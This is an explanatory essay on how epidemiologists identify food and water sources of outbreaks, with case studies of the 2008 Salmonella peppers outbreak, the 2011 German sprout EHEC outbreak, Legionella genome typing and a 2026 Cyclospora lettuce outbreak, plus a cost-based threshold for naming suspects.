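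| Food | Ill | Well | Matched odds ratio | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red salsa | 45 of 47 | 11 of 40 | 47 | 37 |
| Cheese sauce | 43 of 47 | 28 of 40 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Raw jalapeños, in any dish | 45 of 47 | 16 of 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Raw tomatoes, in any dish | 46 of 47 | 29 of 40 | 18 | 1.0 |

The last column adjusts salsa and cheese sauce for each other, and jalapeños and tomatoes for each other. Before adjustment, tomatoes were even more strongly associated with illness than in the national study. After adjustment for jalapeños, the odds ratio for tomatoes fell from 18 to 1.0, as in the invented example. With 244 menu items and no correction for multiple tests, chance alone might have produced a dozen false alarms, but an odds ratio of 37 for salsa is very hard to attribute to chance.

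The data from this restaurant could not show which ingredient was responsible, though, because its salsa contained both raw tomatoes and raw jalapeños. Few people had eaten one without the other, and the confidence interval for that 1.0 ran from 0.01 to 81. The evidence that separated them came from two branches of another Mexican-style chain in northern Texas, where all 21 patients in the matched analysis had eaten the red salsa, compared with 24 of 31 well diners. The matched odds ratio was 13, but it was statistically significant only after adjustment for age and sex, so it is fairly weak evidence on its own. But the chain made its salsa with canned tomatoes, and its salt, garlic and pepper flakes were different brands from those in Wichita Falls, so raw jalapeños were the only ingredient the two salsas could have shared.

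The kitchen's stock was further evidence for jalapeños over tomatoes. In the four days when the Wichita Falls patients ate there, the restaurant used about 25 boxes of tomatoes, of various brands, and probably one box of jalapeños. One contaminated box of jalapeños could explain all the illnesses, whereas contaminated tomatoes would probably have had to arrive in several deliveries.

At a natural-food restaurant in Minnesota, where investigators found some of the well diners through credit card receipts, jalapeños had an odds ratio of 62. At a restaurant in North Carolina, the suspect dish was guacamole that contained serrano peppers but no jalapeños. That analysis included only four patients, but it suggested that jalapeños weren't the only vehicle.

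The Texas team also found that some patients failed to report an ingredient they had eaten. Three of the patients who had eaten at the chain took part in a second national study, in which they were asked to recall specific ingredients. All three had eaten the salsa, but the two who had eaten jalapeños only in the salsa said they had eaten none, presumably because they didn't know what was in it. The national study compared 141 patients with 281 well people and linked the illness to Mexican-style restaurants, salsa and pico de gallo (a fresh salsa of chopped vegetables), but not to any single ingredient.

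In July, investigators in New Mexico, Arizona and the Navajo Nation tried a method that relied less on memory. They asked what food had been in the house, whether or not anyone remembered eating it, and compared 41 households that had a patient with 107 that did not. Households with a patient had 2.9 times the odds of having had a raw jalapeño in the house (matched odds ratio). A parallel study of what the same patients reported eating found no association between jalapeños and illness. Delay must have made their memories worse, since laboratories across the outbreak typically entered a patient's strain in the national database 17 days after the first symptoms.

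The first nationwide warning about jalapeños came on July 9, and the FDA lifted the tomato warning on July 17. Four days later, the agency announced that it had found the outbreak strain in a jalapeño from a Texas distributor, which added the kind of laboratory evidence investigators like to have before settling on a source. The final count in *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011) was 1,500 confirmed cases and two deaths.

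Tomatoes may have made a few people ill, but there is no good evidence that they did. In August 2008 CDC still thought they might have carried some of the early infections. Salsa and guacamole had not stood out in the first study, and of 75 Texas patients who fell ill before June 7, 85% reported eating raw tomatoes and only 39% raw jalapeños. Those percentages are not very persuasive, because they would look the same if patients had forgotten eating peppers. All 33 restaurants with groups of patients served raw tomatoes, but so do most restaurants. Thirty-one of them served jalapeños or serranos, which is much stronger evidence that peppers were the source, though it leaves two restaurants unexplained.

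Hot peppers caused the same difficulty in 2016. Hassan, Rounds and colleagues (2017), in *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Anatum Infections Linked to Imported Hot Peppers*, report that 71% of the first 14 patients interviewed had eaten tomatoes and 36% jalapeños. When the investigators compared these answers with a survey of healthy people's diets, only avocado or guacamole was notably more common among the patients, and the survey had no question about jalapeños. This time interviewers switched to long, unstructured conversations and collected recipes from the restaurants. They eventually found that 14 of 18 patients had definitely or possibly eaten fresh hot peppers. The investigators never established which kind of pepper or which farm was responsible.

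### Cucumbers and sprouts, 2011

On May 19, 2011, officials in Hamburg asked the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, to help with three children who had haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a complication of some *E. coli* infections that destroys red blood cells and can cause kidney failure. The team arrived the next day and found that many adults had it too, which is unusual. The institute's *Final presentation and evaluation of epidemiological findings in the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak* (2011) reports 3,842 cases, including 855 of HUS, and 53 deaths. EHEC is the group of *E. coli* that includes O157:H7, and O104:H4 is a much rarer type.

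The inquiry began much like the American one. In the first interviews, only 3 of 12 patients said they had eaten sprouts. The patients seemed to be careful, health-conscious eaters, so the investigators doubted that many had forgotten eating them. Following standard practice, they left sprouts out of the first case-control study. That study linked the illness to raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, and on May 25 the institute and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) advised people, particularly in northern Germany, not to eat any of them raw. In the announcement, reproduced in Bionity's *Preliminary results of the EHEC/HUS Study*, the two institutes warned that other foods might be involved.

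A day later, laboratory tests found toxin-producing *E. coli* on Spanish cucumbers, and Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced the finding to the press. The tests had shown only that the bacteria belonged to the same broad group as the outbreak strain, but the finding must have looked like confirmation because interviews had also pointed to cucumbers. Further work ruled out a link to the outbreak, according to Mellmann, Harmsen and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak*. The cucumbers were contaminated, but with a different strain from the one that was killing people.

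Better evidence came from the payment system of a company in Frankfurt, far south of the main outbreak. Sixty employees developed bloody diarrhea, and 18 of them developed HUS. They worked at two sites whose canteens cooked different main dishes but received salad bar items, fruit, desserts and asparagus dishes from the same central kitchen. Staff could not pay in cash, so the caterer had electronic records of what each person bought. Wilking, Götsch and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Risk Factors for Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli by Payment Information*, used these records to compare 23 early patients with 30 healthy colleagues.

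Twenty of the patients had bought something from the salad bar, compared with 16 of the colleagues. The odds ratio is (20 × 14) / (3 × 16), or 5.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 24. Desserts, fruit and asparagus showed no association with the illness. These figures came from till records, so they didn't depend on anyone's memory. But the salad bar offered 30 items, and the till didn't distinguish between them. By the time sprouts came under suspicion, the investigators thought it was too late to ask people which items they had eaten, because weeks had passed and the news coverage would have influenced their answers.

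Payment records have other weaknesses. People leave food uneaten or buy it for a colleague, and three of the Frankfurt patients had no salad bar purchase on record. But Wilking and colleagues list several outbreaks in which such records helped, including credit card data in an outbreak linked to beef sausages in Denmark and loyalty card data in a parasite outbreak in Canada. They recommend that investigators use the records early and save them before they are routinely deleted.

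The institute's next case-control study, which included questions about sprouts, compared 26 adults with HUS and 81 well neighbours. Sprouts had a matched odds ratio of 4.4 and cucumbers had an odds ratio of 3.5, but only 6 of 24 patients remembered eating sprouts, while 22 of 25 remembered eating cucumbers. When the analysts put both foods into one model, the odds ratios were 5.8 for sprouts and 6.0 for cucumbers. From these interviews alone, investigators could reasonably have gone on blaming cucumbers.

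Interviewers later re-interviewed some of the people who had denied eating sprouts or weren't sure. Three of eight patients now said they definitely had eaten them, while none of 37 controls changed their answer. Extrapolating from this, the institute estimated that about 52% of the patients would have remembered sprouts after a second interview. That estimate is based on only eight patients, some of whom may have been influenced by what they had read, or tried harder than the controls to find an explanation.

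The study that finally distinguished between the vegetables as possible sources used one restaurant's recipes. Ten groups of diners, including tour parties, had eaten there between May 12 and 16. The researchers used photographs and the restaurant's booking lists to establish which dish each person had ordered, then asked the chef what went into it. Diners could recognise their meal without having to remember a garnish. Since the team had a list of everyone in the groups, it could run a cohort study and calculate attack rates for the 152 people with usable information.

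| Ingredient | Ill among those served it | Ill among those not served it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprouts | 31 of 115 (27%) | 0 of 37 (0%) | 14.2 |
| Tomatoes | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17 of 102 (17%) | 1.7 |
| Cucumbers | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17 of 102 (17%) | 1.7 |

The people served tomatoes fell ill slightly more often than the people served sprouts. But nobody got sick without being served sprouts, whereas 17 people got sick without being served tomatoes, and this difference is the evidence against the sprouts. The relative risk for sprouts can't be calculated by simple division because the attack rate among people who weren't served them was zero. The researchers used a method that allows for this and estimated the relative risk at 14.2, with a lower limit of 2.6 and no upper limit. Because sprouts were in most of the dishes, about 23 of the 31 patients would have been served them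 even if sprouts were harmless. The fact that all 31 were served sprouts is therefore good evidence, but weaker than it sounds.

The same thing had happened in three earlier studies of travel groups, in which lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes partly explained the illnesses but no food explained all of them. When investigators went back to those restaurants and asked about sprouts, they learned that the sprouts had been served in salads or as a garnish, and could account for every patient. Officials announced on June 5 that they suspected sprouts, and on June 10 they warned people not to eat them. Deliveries to 41 places where people had fallen ill led back to a single sprout producer in Lower Saxony, which had used fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

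Food Safety News' *Profile of Germany's catastrophic sproutbreak* reports that the researchers suggested departing from the usual guidelines by testing foods that are hard to remember even when fewer than half of the patients mention them. This seems right, although it makes false alarms more likely. A false alarm on a questionnaire does little harm if investigators check it against recipes or receipts before telling the public.

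### What the mistakes cost, and who paid

A report from the Pew Charitable Trusts cites estimates that tomato growers lost more than $100 million in Florida and nearly $14 million in Georgia, and notes that nobody ever found a contaminated tomato.

The growers also lost in court. A group of them sued in 2013, arguing that the warnings had destroyed the value of their crop and that the Constitution required the government to compensate them, as it does when the government takes private property. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in October 2015 because the FDA had only given advice and had not stopped anyone from selling tomatoes. The judges called the question of whether the advice was correct "academic". They were "not unsympathetic" to the growers, according to *Seeing Red* (2016) in the *Harvard Law & Policy Review*, but held that governments need the most freedom when they are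 protecting public health. Another appeals court rejected a separate $15 million claim from Seaside Farm in South Carolina, according to Food Safety News' *Another tomato grower loses claim regarding 2008 outbreak* (2016).

The losses were larger in Europe. Spanish cucumber growers may have lost as much as $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *German court Spanish cucumber grower should be compensated for being wrongly accused* (2015). The European Union paid €227 million to producers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce, courgettes and sweet peppers across its member states, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). If the weekly estimate is even roughly right, that payment could have covered only part of the losses.

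The officials argued that waiting would have been worse. In a statement quoted by Just Food, Prüfer-Storcks said it would have been "irresponsible to hold back" and that human life mattered more than economic interests. This is a strong argument, because hospitals were admitting new HUS patients every day in late May, and if cucumbers had been the source, more people would have died during a week's silence. The salad warning may also have helped by accident, since people who gave up mixed salads probably ate fewer sprouts. But it can't be credited with ending the outbreak, because the number of people falling ill had peaked around May 22, three days before the warning.

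A mistaken warning can also harm people's health by leaving them exposed to the real source. The nationwide tomato warning came 32 days before the first nationwide warning about jalapeños. Nearly all the patients from the Texas chain ate there between June 2 and 12, about when the FDA was telling Texans to avoid raw tomatoes. The chain's salsa contained no raw tomatoes, so a customer could have followed the FDA's advice and still gotten sick.

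German courts distinguished between warning about a type of food and naming a company. Two vegetable producers sued the federal government and BfR over the advice of May 25, and a Berlin court dismissed their claims. It found that the severity of the illness justified the advice and that the agencies had been open about their uncertainty. The producers withdrew their appeals in 2015 after the appeal court indicated that it agreed.

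Hamburg did worse. Its officials had named Spanish suppliers, including Frunet, a cooperative in Málaga, and in October 2015 a court ruled that the city owed Frunet compensation. The city said it would appeal, and the dispute was settled about six years after the outbreak. HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* reports that two Spanish companies had claimed €2.28 million. They received an undisclosed amount, reportedly six figures, for the extra harm of being named, and nothing from the city for the general collapse in vegetable sales. A trader at Frunet said hardly any customers came back, even after it was clear that the company had nothing to do with the outbreak.

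## Matching germs and tracing supplies back to an origin

Typing, a laboratory comparison of germs, showed in 2011 that the Spanish cucumbers carried a different strain from the one making people sick. It can rule out a suspected source even when the dates and interviews both point to it. But a laboratory can only type germs that somebody has collected, and people have usually eaten or thrown away a contaminated lettuce before the first patient sees a doctor. So for food, investigators also use traceback, following delivery records back from the places where patients ate until the supply lines meet.

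### From seven genes to the whole genome

The crudest way to type *Legionella* is by serogroup, which laboratories identify with antibodies. Investigators can rule out a water system if its bacteria belong to a different serogroup from the patients' bacteria, but a match is only weak evidence that the system was the source, because many unrelated strains share a serogroup.

Sequence-based typing is more precise. The laboratory reads part of each of seven genes in the bacterium. Each known variant of a gene has a number, and the laboratory writes the seven numbers in a fixed order. A strain with the numbers 2, 3, 9, 10, 2, 1, 6 is sequence type 23, or ST23. The laboratories that compared bacteria from the two women in the 2005 French hotel case used an earlier version with six genes.

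Seven genes are a tiny part of a genome with more than three million letters, so two bacteria of the same sequence type may still differ in hundreds of places. Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of those letters. Laboratories can then extend the numbering system to far more genes (1,521 in one scheme for *Legionella*) or count the single letters that differ between two strains. Counting letters takes care because *Legionella* picks up stretches of DNA from other bacteria, and one swap can change many letters at once. David, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *Seeding and Establishment of Legionella pneumophila in Hospitals*, compared 229 genomes of ST1 and close relatives. Swapped stretches contained 97% of the letter differences, and the team removed those stretches before counting.

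How much a match proves depends on how common the strain is:

weight of a match = P(match if the suspect is the source) / P(match if it is not)

Suppose that inspectors sample a building thoroughly enough to find the infecting strain 98% of the time if the building was the source. If 1 in 200 buildings carries that strain, a match multiplies the odds that this building was the source by 0.98 / 0.005, or about 200. If 1 in 5 carries it, a match multiplies the odds by only about 5.

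The strength of a mismatch as evidence depends much less on how rare the strain is. With the same sampling, a mismatch divides the odds by about 50 for the rare strain and 40 for the common one. That is why typing is often better at ruling out a suspected source than at confirming one. The strength of a mismatch does depend on the sampling. If inspectors took only a couple of samples and would have missed the infecting strain half the time, a mismatch only about halves the odds.

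### A hospital that sequencing cleared

*Role of Next-Generation Sequencing in Excluding the Nosocomial Origin of a Case* (Paglione, Mannavola and colleagues, 2026) describes a 59-year-old baker with severe rheumatoid arthritis who developed Legionnaires' disease while he was a patient in an Italian hospital. He had been taking drugs that suppress the immune system, which made him more vulnerable to *Legionella*. The standard urine test and the antibody tests were negative. Doctors learned of the infection only because the laboratory grew *Legionella pneumophila* from fluid taken from his lungs. The strain belonged to serogroup 10, which the urine test often misses.

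The hospital then tested several water outlets in his room and found *Legionella pneumophila* there too. Without typing, the case would have looked solved, since the patient had fallen ill in the hospital and the same species was in his taps.

But sequencing showed that the four strains from the water were identical to each other at every gene the laboratory compared, while the patient's strain was unrelated to them and carried different antibiotic resistance genes. The patient, who had several other infections, later died. Paglione and colleagues conclude that the genetic results rule out the hospital's water system as the source, which they note matters for legal liability as well as infection control.

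That conclusion is a little too strong. The team sampled the patient's room, and some hospitals have more than one strain in their pipes. The results make it very unlikely that the strain in his taps infected him, but they can't rule out a second strain elsewhere in the building. Whether or not the water infected him, the hospital still had to deal with the contamination.

### Close matches between unrelated places

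ST1 is difficult for investigators because it turns up in so many places, including hospitals in several countries. David and colleagues found that bacteria from a French hospital in 2011 and an Australian one in 2013 differed by only 14 DNA letters, after the team had removed the swapped DNA. Two samples from a single English hospital could differ by 25. Strains from three hospitals in the Copenhagen area, no more than 10 km apart, differed by 2 to 8 letters. The local water supply may have carried the bacteria into all three.

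An investigator who counted only letter differences could therefore blame the wrong hospital. A better test is whether the patient's strain descends from the common ancestor of the strains in the hospital's water. For this test, the laboratory needs several water samples from the hospital and strains from elsewhere for comparison. The team applied this test to 28 patients with a suspected hospital source.

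| Result | Patients | Strength of the genetic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the hospital's branch, fewer than 5 letters from the nearest water sample | 13 | Strong |
| On the hospital's branch, more than 5 letters away | 2 | Good |
| Fewer than 5 letters away, but not on the branch formed by the hospital's samples | 7 | Cannot exclude another source |
| Fewer than 5 letters away, but the hospital had only one water sample | 6 | Cannot exclude another source |

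All 28 patients' strains were genetically closer to strains from the suspected hospital than to those from any other place in the collection, but for 13 patients the genetic evidence could not rule out infection somewhere else. One patient in the second row had a strain that differed from the nearest water sample by 33 genetic letters. If the laboratory had compared only those two, it might have wrongly cleared the hospital. David and colleagues recommend taking at least three water samples, but for some patients at the English hospital, the laboratory would have needed 15 to be fairly sure of getting a clear answer.

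A single building can also contain several sources. Between November 2011 and July 2012, 44 guests and workers at a hotel in Calpe, Spain, caught Legionnaires' disease, and six died. *Genomic Investigation of a Legionellosis Outbreak in a Persistently Colonized Hotel* (Sánchez-Busó, Guiral and colleagues, 2016) reports that most of the patients whose samples could be typed had ST23, which inspectors also found in the spa pool. Only seven of the 44 had been in the spa, but smoke tests and airflow models showed that droplets from it could easily reach the hotel lobby, partly through the air conditioning.

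But the spa wasn't the source for everyone. A couple who had shared a room had a different strain. Neither of their samples gave a complete set of seven numbers, but together they fitted ST578, which inspectors also found in biofilm (the slime inside pipes and taps) from many of the hotel's rooms. If the hotel had closed only its spa, a second source would have remained. All of these patients' infections came from the hotel, but knowing that wasn't enough to work out what to repair.

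In Calpe, the laboratory grew bacteria from only 4 of the 14 patient samples it received. For the couple, it read DNA directly from what they had coughed up, which gave useful but incomplete results. Most patients with Legionnaires' disease have only a urine test, which provides no bacteria for identifying the strain, and rapid DNA tests don't distinguish between strains either. For these patients, investigators have to rely on dates, places and evidence from other patients.

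### Traceback as a search for convergence

A traceback starts with patients who know where and when they ate the suspect food. Investigators ask each restaurant or shop for its invoices from the days before those meals, then ask the distributors where they bought the food, and continue up the supply chain. Each line of supply is called a "leg". If the legs from several unrelated restaurants or shops meet at one supplier, that supplier becomes the main suspect.

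Investigators don't need to trace every patient's food, because a few supply trails with good records are more useful than hundreds based on guesses about what someone ate. FDA's *Cyclospora cayetanensis/Parsley/Aug 2025* describes a traceback that covered 33 patients who had eaten meals with parsley.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the traceback legs were to meet by chance. If a supplier has a share *s* of the market, and *n* restaurants choose their suppliers independently, the probability that all of them use this supplier is *s*ⁿ. If the supplier has 20% of the market and there are four restaurants, the probability is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If five such suppliers make up the market, the chance that all four restaurants share *some* supplier is 1 in 125, which is the fairer figure if nobody named a suspect in advance. If a supplier has 60% of the market, four legs would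 meet there by chance about one time in eight. Branches of one restaurant chain don't choose independently, because head office often buys for all of them, so ten branches may provide little more evidence than one leg.

Traceback legs often don't all meet at one point. *FDA withholds key information in outbreak investigation reports* (Beach, 2026) describes an outbreak at Mexican-style restaurants in which four of five legs met at one importer. The fifth might reflect a missing invoice, a patient who was infected somewhere else, or a second source. The importer had bought the food from a shipper that used two growers, so the legs split again further upstream. Splits like this are common, and they mean the contamination could have happened at the meeting point or at any supplier upstream of it.

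### Cyclospora, 2026: the restaurants

*Cyclospora* is a microscopic parasite that causes watery diarrhea, sometimes for weeks. It spreads through human faeces and usually reaches fresh produce through contaminated soil or water. Symptoms typically begin two days to two weeks after infection, so patients have to remember two weeks of meals.

Michigan normally records 40 to 50 cases a year. It found 58 between June 21 and 27, 2026, and the state's health department alerted CDC. On July 13, the department told the public that people had repeatedly mentioned lettuce in interviews, although it had not identified any product, grower or supplier (MDHHS, 2026). CDC's *Transcript* (2026) of a press briefing the next day shows that federal officials still had not confirmed a food source.

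The first federal case count to name a place appeared that week. According to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), 1,644 people in five states had a confirmed infection and had reported eating at Taco Bell, a fast-food chain. The count included only people who reported eating there, so the total was not evidence that the chain was the source. EFSA's manual warns about this kind of circularity.

The main evidence came from Michigan's interviews, which Hasan, Leahy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cyclosporiasis Outbreak in Michigan, May–July 2026*. Interviewers reached 3,114 patients, and 69.6% of them had eaten at "Chain A", which Food Safety Magazine's *Interim Report Details Michigan's Cyclospora Outbreak Investigation, Early Epidemiologic Evidence* (2026) identifies as Taco Bell. Among Michigan patients who had caught *Cyclospora* in the US between 2022 and 2025, only 2.2% had reported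 eating there. The odds ratio is about 100, which is very persuasive. Even if interviewers in earlier years asked less carefully about restaurants and the true figure for those years was 20%, the odds ratio would still be about 9.

CDC and the FDA most prominently quoted a different figure. Investigators looked up the ingredients in meals eaten by 190 patients at the chain and found that 170 of them (89.5%, which officials rounded to 90%) had eaten something with iceberg lettuce.

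The patients' odds of having eaten lettuce were 170 to 20, or 8.5. Nobody asked healthy customers what they had ordered, and without that comparison group we can infer little from these odds about whether lettuce was the source.

| Share of healthy customers who ate lettuce (hypothetical) | Odds ratio for lettuce |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.9 |

Lettuce is in a lot of what Taco Bell sells, so the last two rows are quite plausible.

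The 90% figure is more useful for ruling out the alternatives. Only 57.4% of the 190 patients had eaten tomatoes at the chain, 17.9% had eaten onions and 8.4% had eaten cilantro. If tomatoes had been the only source, more than 40% of the patients would have fallen ill without eating any. Forgetfulness explained similar gaps for the jalapeños and the sprouts, but it can't easily explain this one, because the investigators identified the ingredients from the meals instead of relying on patients to remember a garnish. The chain uses few kinds of raw produce, so ruling out the others left lettuce as the obvious suspect.

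Hasan and colleagues warn that their findings don't confirm any food as the source, since they had no control group, product samples or traceback. They also looked at 946 patients who didn't recall eating at Taco Bell. Of the 700 who gave an answer about iceberg lettuce, 52.9% had eaten some, a higher share than in comparable surveys of what people normally eat. These patients fell ill at about the same time as the chain's customers, which suggested that a contaminated food had reached both Taco Bell and other places.

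### From the restaurants to the processor

On July 16 the FDA announced that it had traced supplies from Taco Bell restaurants where patients had eaten to a single supplier of shredded iceberg lettuce. The next day it named the supplier as Taylor Farms de Mexico, in the state of Guanajuato, according to FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026). In 2013 the agency had traced the restaurant clusters in Iowa and Nebraska to the same company. Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico.

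CDC noted that not all Taco Bell restaurants in the affected states got their lettuce from this supplier, so the traces could have led elsewhere. Their convergence therefore means more than it might have if all the chain's branches shared one supplier. The agencies did not publish how often customers fell ill at branches with and without the Mexican lettuce, a comparison that would have settled the question.

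The recall also showed that "Taco Bell" was an incomplete answer. The lettuce had gone to other restaurants, food service companies and Walmart stores, and the FDA eventually confirmed deliveries to 31 states. CDC's first advice covered only this supplier's lettuce at Taco Bell restaurants in five states, so until the recall notice came out, someone could have followed the advice and still eaten a bag of the same lettuce from Walmart.

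CDC later changed who counted as part of the outbreak.

| Date | Who counted as a case | Cases | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | People who reported eating at Taco Bell | 1,644 | 5 |
| July 24 | The same | 1,947 | 9 |
| August 5 | People who reported eating at Taco Bell or eating the recalled lettuce | 6,358 | 15 |
| September 11 | People who reported the processor's lettuce from anywhere, including the earlier Taco Bell cases | 12,883 | 21 |

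The count more than tripled between the second and third rows, partly because of the new definition and partly because a case can take six weeks to reach the federal total. The increase therefore doesn't show that the recall failed. The first count may also have been too broad because it included people who fell ill as early as May 13. The next count began on June 22, so CDC had probably removed some Taco Bell customers with unrelated infections.

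The final count includes 570 people who went to hospital and two who died, both in Michigan. This was the largest *Cyclospora* outbreak in US history. Laboratories confirmed 19,595 infections acquired in the US between May and August, and roughly a third of these were not counted in the outbreak. Some of these people may have eaten the same lettuce without knowing it, and others belonged to separate outbreaks.

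CDC reports that more than 1,000 infections occurred on the worst day before the recall, and fewer than two a day on average in August. The drop fits the lettuce explanation well but doesn't prove it. Some Michigan branches told Restaurant Dive (2026) that they had already stopped serving lettuce by July 10. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also points out that the growing season in central Mexico ends in early summer, so the supply of contaminated lettuce might have ended anyway.

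### A false positive and a denial

On July 18 the FDA announced that a sample of Taylor Farms lettuce had tested positive for *Cyclospora*. It withdrew the result a day later, after its experts reviewed the data and decided that the test had not detected the parasite. Taylor Farms wrote on its website that the agency had apologized, according to Food Safety Tech's *FDA Backpedals on Cyclospora Investigation With False Postive Announcement* (2026).

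The agency insisted that the error did not change its case, which rested on the interviews and the traceback. It was right, since neither had relied on the test. But the error gave the company a good reason to question the laboratory work, and Axios' *Cyclospora investigation still points to recalled lettuce, FDA says* (2026) noted that it also risked confusing consumers about which products to avoid.

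Taylor Farms continued to dispute its role. *Taylor Farms says it's not responsible for Cyclospora outbreak* (Beach, 2026) reports that the company's own tests had found no contamination. In August the company stressed that the FDA had no confirmed positive product sample and added, "We are confident in our food and food safety systems" (Taylor Farms' *Information Regarding Cyclospora and Recall*, 2026).

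The negative tests are weak evidence in the company's favour. By the time anyone tests for an outbreak, people have eaten the lettuce that made patients ill, or it has gone off. A later batch is about equally likely to test clean whether or not an earlier one was contaminated. FDA inspectors also found no contamination when they visited the company's plant and farms in August 2013, according to Food Engineering's *Taylor Farms resumes production after cyclospora outbreak* (2013), but that did not establish that the plant and farms had been clean in June.

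Investigators also genotyped the parasites. Laboratories cannot yet trace *Cyclospora* as precisely as they can trace *Legionella* with whole-genome sequencing, so they compare a limited set of genetic markers. By August 20, CDC could report that the parasites from patients in the outbreak were genetically related. This supports a single source but doesn't identify the supplier, because it links the patients only to one another. The result would have been the same if the lettuce had come from a different supplier.

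### From the processor to the farm

Taylor Farms had already said in its recall statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026), that the FDA's traceback indicated one independent farm as the possible source. The farm accounts for less than 1% of the US iceberg supply. If the statement is accurate, it is better evidence than the convergence on the processor. Many restaurants would use a company as large as Taylor Farms anyway, but several legs of a traceback would rarely lead to such a small farm by chance.

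FDA inspectors visited the plant and several growers in August and September, and sampled water, soil, sediment and lettuce. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation* that two samples were positive. One came from a tank of outgoing wastewater at the processing plant, and the other from a drainage ditch at a grower that the traceback had already identified.

These findings certainly strengthen the link between the company and the outbreak, but Beach overstates them in writing that they "cement" it. The laboratory had genotyped both samples by then, but the FDA had not finished comparing them with the parasites from patients. Until it does, the wastewater could turn out to be like the taps in the Italian hospital, which had the same species as the patients but a different strain. It is also not known how many ditches in the region would test positive in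 a normal September. The FDA says it doesn't have enough evidence to determine how the contamination happened.

Finding the parasite in the plant's wastewater tank also doesn't show whether the plant or the farm was the source, because water that has washed contaminated lettuce will contain the parasite even if the plant did nothing wrong. But a plant can spread contamination by washing lettuce from several farms in the same water. According to Beach's August article, the FDA criticized this plant in 2013 for using recycled wash water, which could spread the parasite from one batch to another. If wash water spread the parasite this way in 2026, the farm and the plant both contributed, and a small farm could have contaminated far more lettuce than it grew. After its latest inspection, the FDA listed three problems at the plant, and on October 1 it put the company on an import alert, a list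 of firms whose products officials can detain at the border.

So the outbreak has at least three answers, and each is useful to different people.

| Answer | Main evidence | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell | Patient interviews | Customers could avoid the lettuce there, and branches could stop serving it |
| Taylor Farms de Mexico | Convergence of supply lines | The company could recall the lettuce everywhere |
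| One independent grower | Traceback, and the parasite in a drainage ditch | Buyers could stop using the farm, and inspectors could look for the sewage |

The first answer identifies where many patients were exposed, but not those who bought the lettuce elsewhere. The third may be the origin, but that would not explain how human faeces reached the field. ABC13 Houston's *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reported in September that this was still unclear. The FDA has since closed its outbreak investigation, according to Consumer Reports' *The Cyclospora Outbreak Is Over. The Gaps It Exposed Are Not* (2026).

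### How agencies combine the evidence

Agencies weigh three kinds of evidence: epidemiological evidence from patients, traceback, and laboratory results. In July 2026 the FDA named Taylor Farms based on the first two. Insisting on all three would be unreasonable, because a positive food sample is often impossible to get.

If the kinds of evidence are independent of one another, an investigator can multiply their weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a processor is one of many plausible sources and starts at odds of 1 to 50. Interviews that fit its product 20 times better than the alternatives raise the odds to 20 to 50. If supply routes converge on the processor, and this is 30 times likelier if it is the source, the odds rise to 600 to 50, or 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. A positive test with a weight of 10 would raise the probability to 99%, and withdrawing that test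 would only return it to 92%.

Suppose the interview evidence is just as strong, but the supply lines don't lead back to a common supplier, which is five times as likely if the suspected food is not the source. The probability that it is the source then falls to about 7%. The probability for tomatoes should have fallen in roughly this way in 2008, when the traceback found no common supplier.

Real evidence is less independent than this. Traceback investigators look up invoices for whichever food they suspect from the interviews. If they suspect the wrong food, the invoices may still converge on a large supplier that didn't cause the outbreak. A strain match between patient and food is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on what patients remember.

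### The threshold for naming a source

Even with good evidence, an agency has to decide how much is enough to accuse a suspect. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is the source, *F* the harm from a false accusation, and *D* the harm from delay if the suspect is the source. *F* includes lost sales, lost trust in later warnings, and illnesses among people who keep eating the real source. *D* is mainly the illnesses that occur while the agency waits.

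Naming the suspect now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only if the suspect is innocent. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Naming is better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *D*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *D*), so the agency should name the suspect once *p* is higher than

*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If a false accusation does 40 units of harm and delay does 160, the probability threshold for naming a suspected source is 40 / 200, or 0.2. At that probability, naming and waiting both have an expected harm of 32. At a probability of 0.5, the expected harm is 20 for naming and 80 for waiting.

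The formula only puts numbers on Prüfer-Storcks's argument in Hamburg against holding back, though a threshold of 0.2 may seem shockingly low. An agency that always acted exactly at that threshold would be wrong four times out of five. The best objection is that *F* isn't fixed. After a few false alarms people stop listening, so each new one does more harm than the last, and the threshold should rise.

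*F* also depends on what the agency announces. Michigan's July 13 warning about lettuce in general spread the harm over many growers and could be withdrawn within days. Naming a company can ruin it. If that raises *F* from 40 to 640 and *D* stays at 160, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. An agency that puts the probability at 50% should then warn people about the food but withhold the company's name for now. German courts made much the same distinction after the 2011 outbreak.

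*D* should be the harm done while waiting for the next piece of evidence that could change the decision. This is usually much less than the harm done by waiting forever. If a decisive test result is due tomorrow, *D* is one day's illnesses. At the height of the *Cyclospora* outbreak, even one day's wait did a lot of harm. Food Safety Magazine's *With Cyclospora Lettuce Outbreak Over, Taylor Farms Speaks Up* reports that the recall came 22 days after Michigan had alerted CDC, and that Consumer Reports later wrote to the FDA about "notable delays". But investigators probably spent most of those 22 days on interviews and invoices, rather than delaying action against a known suspect.

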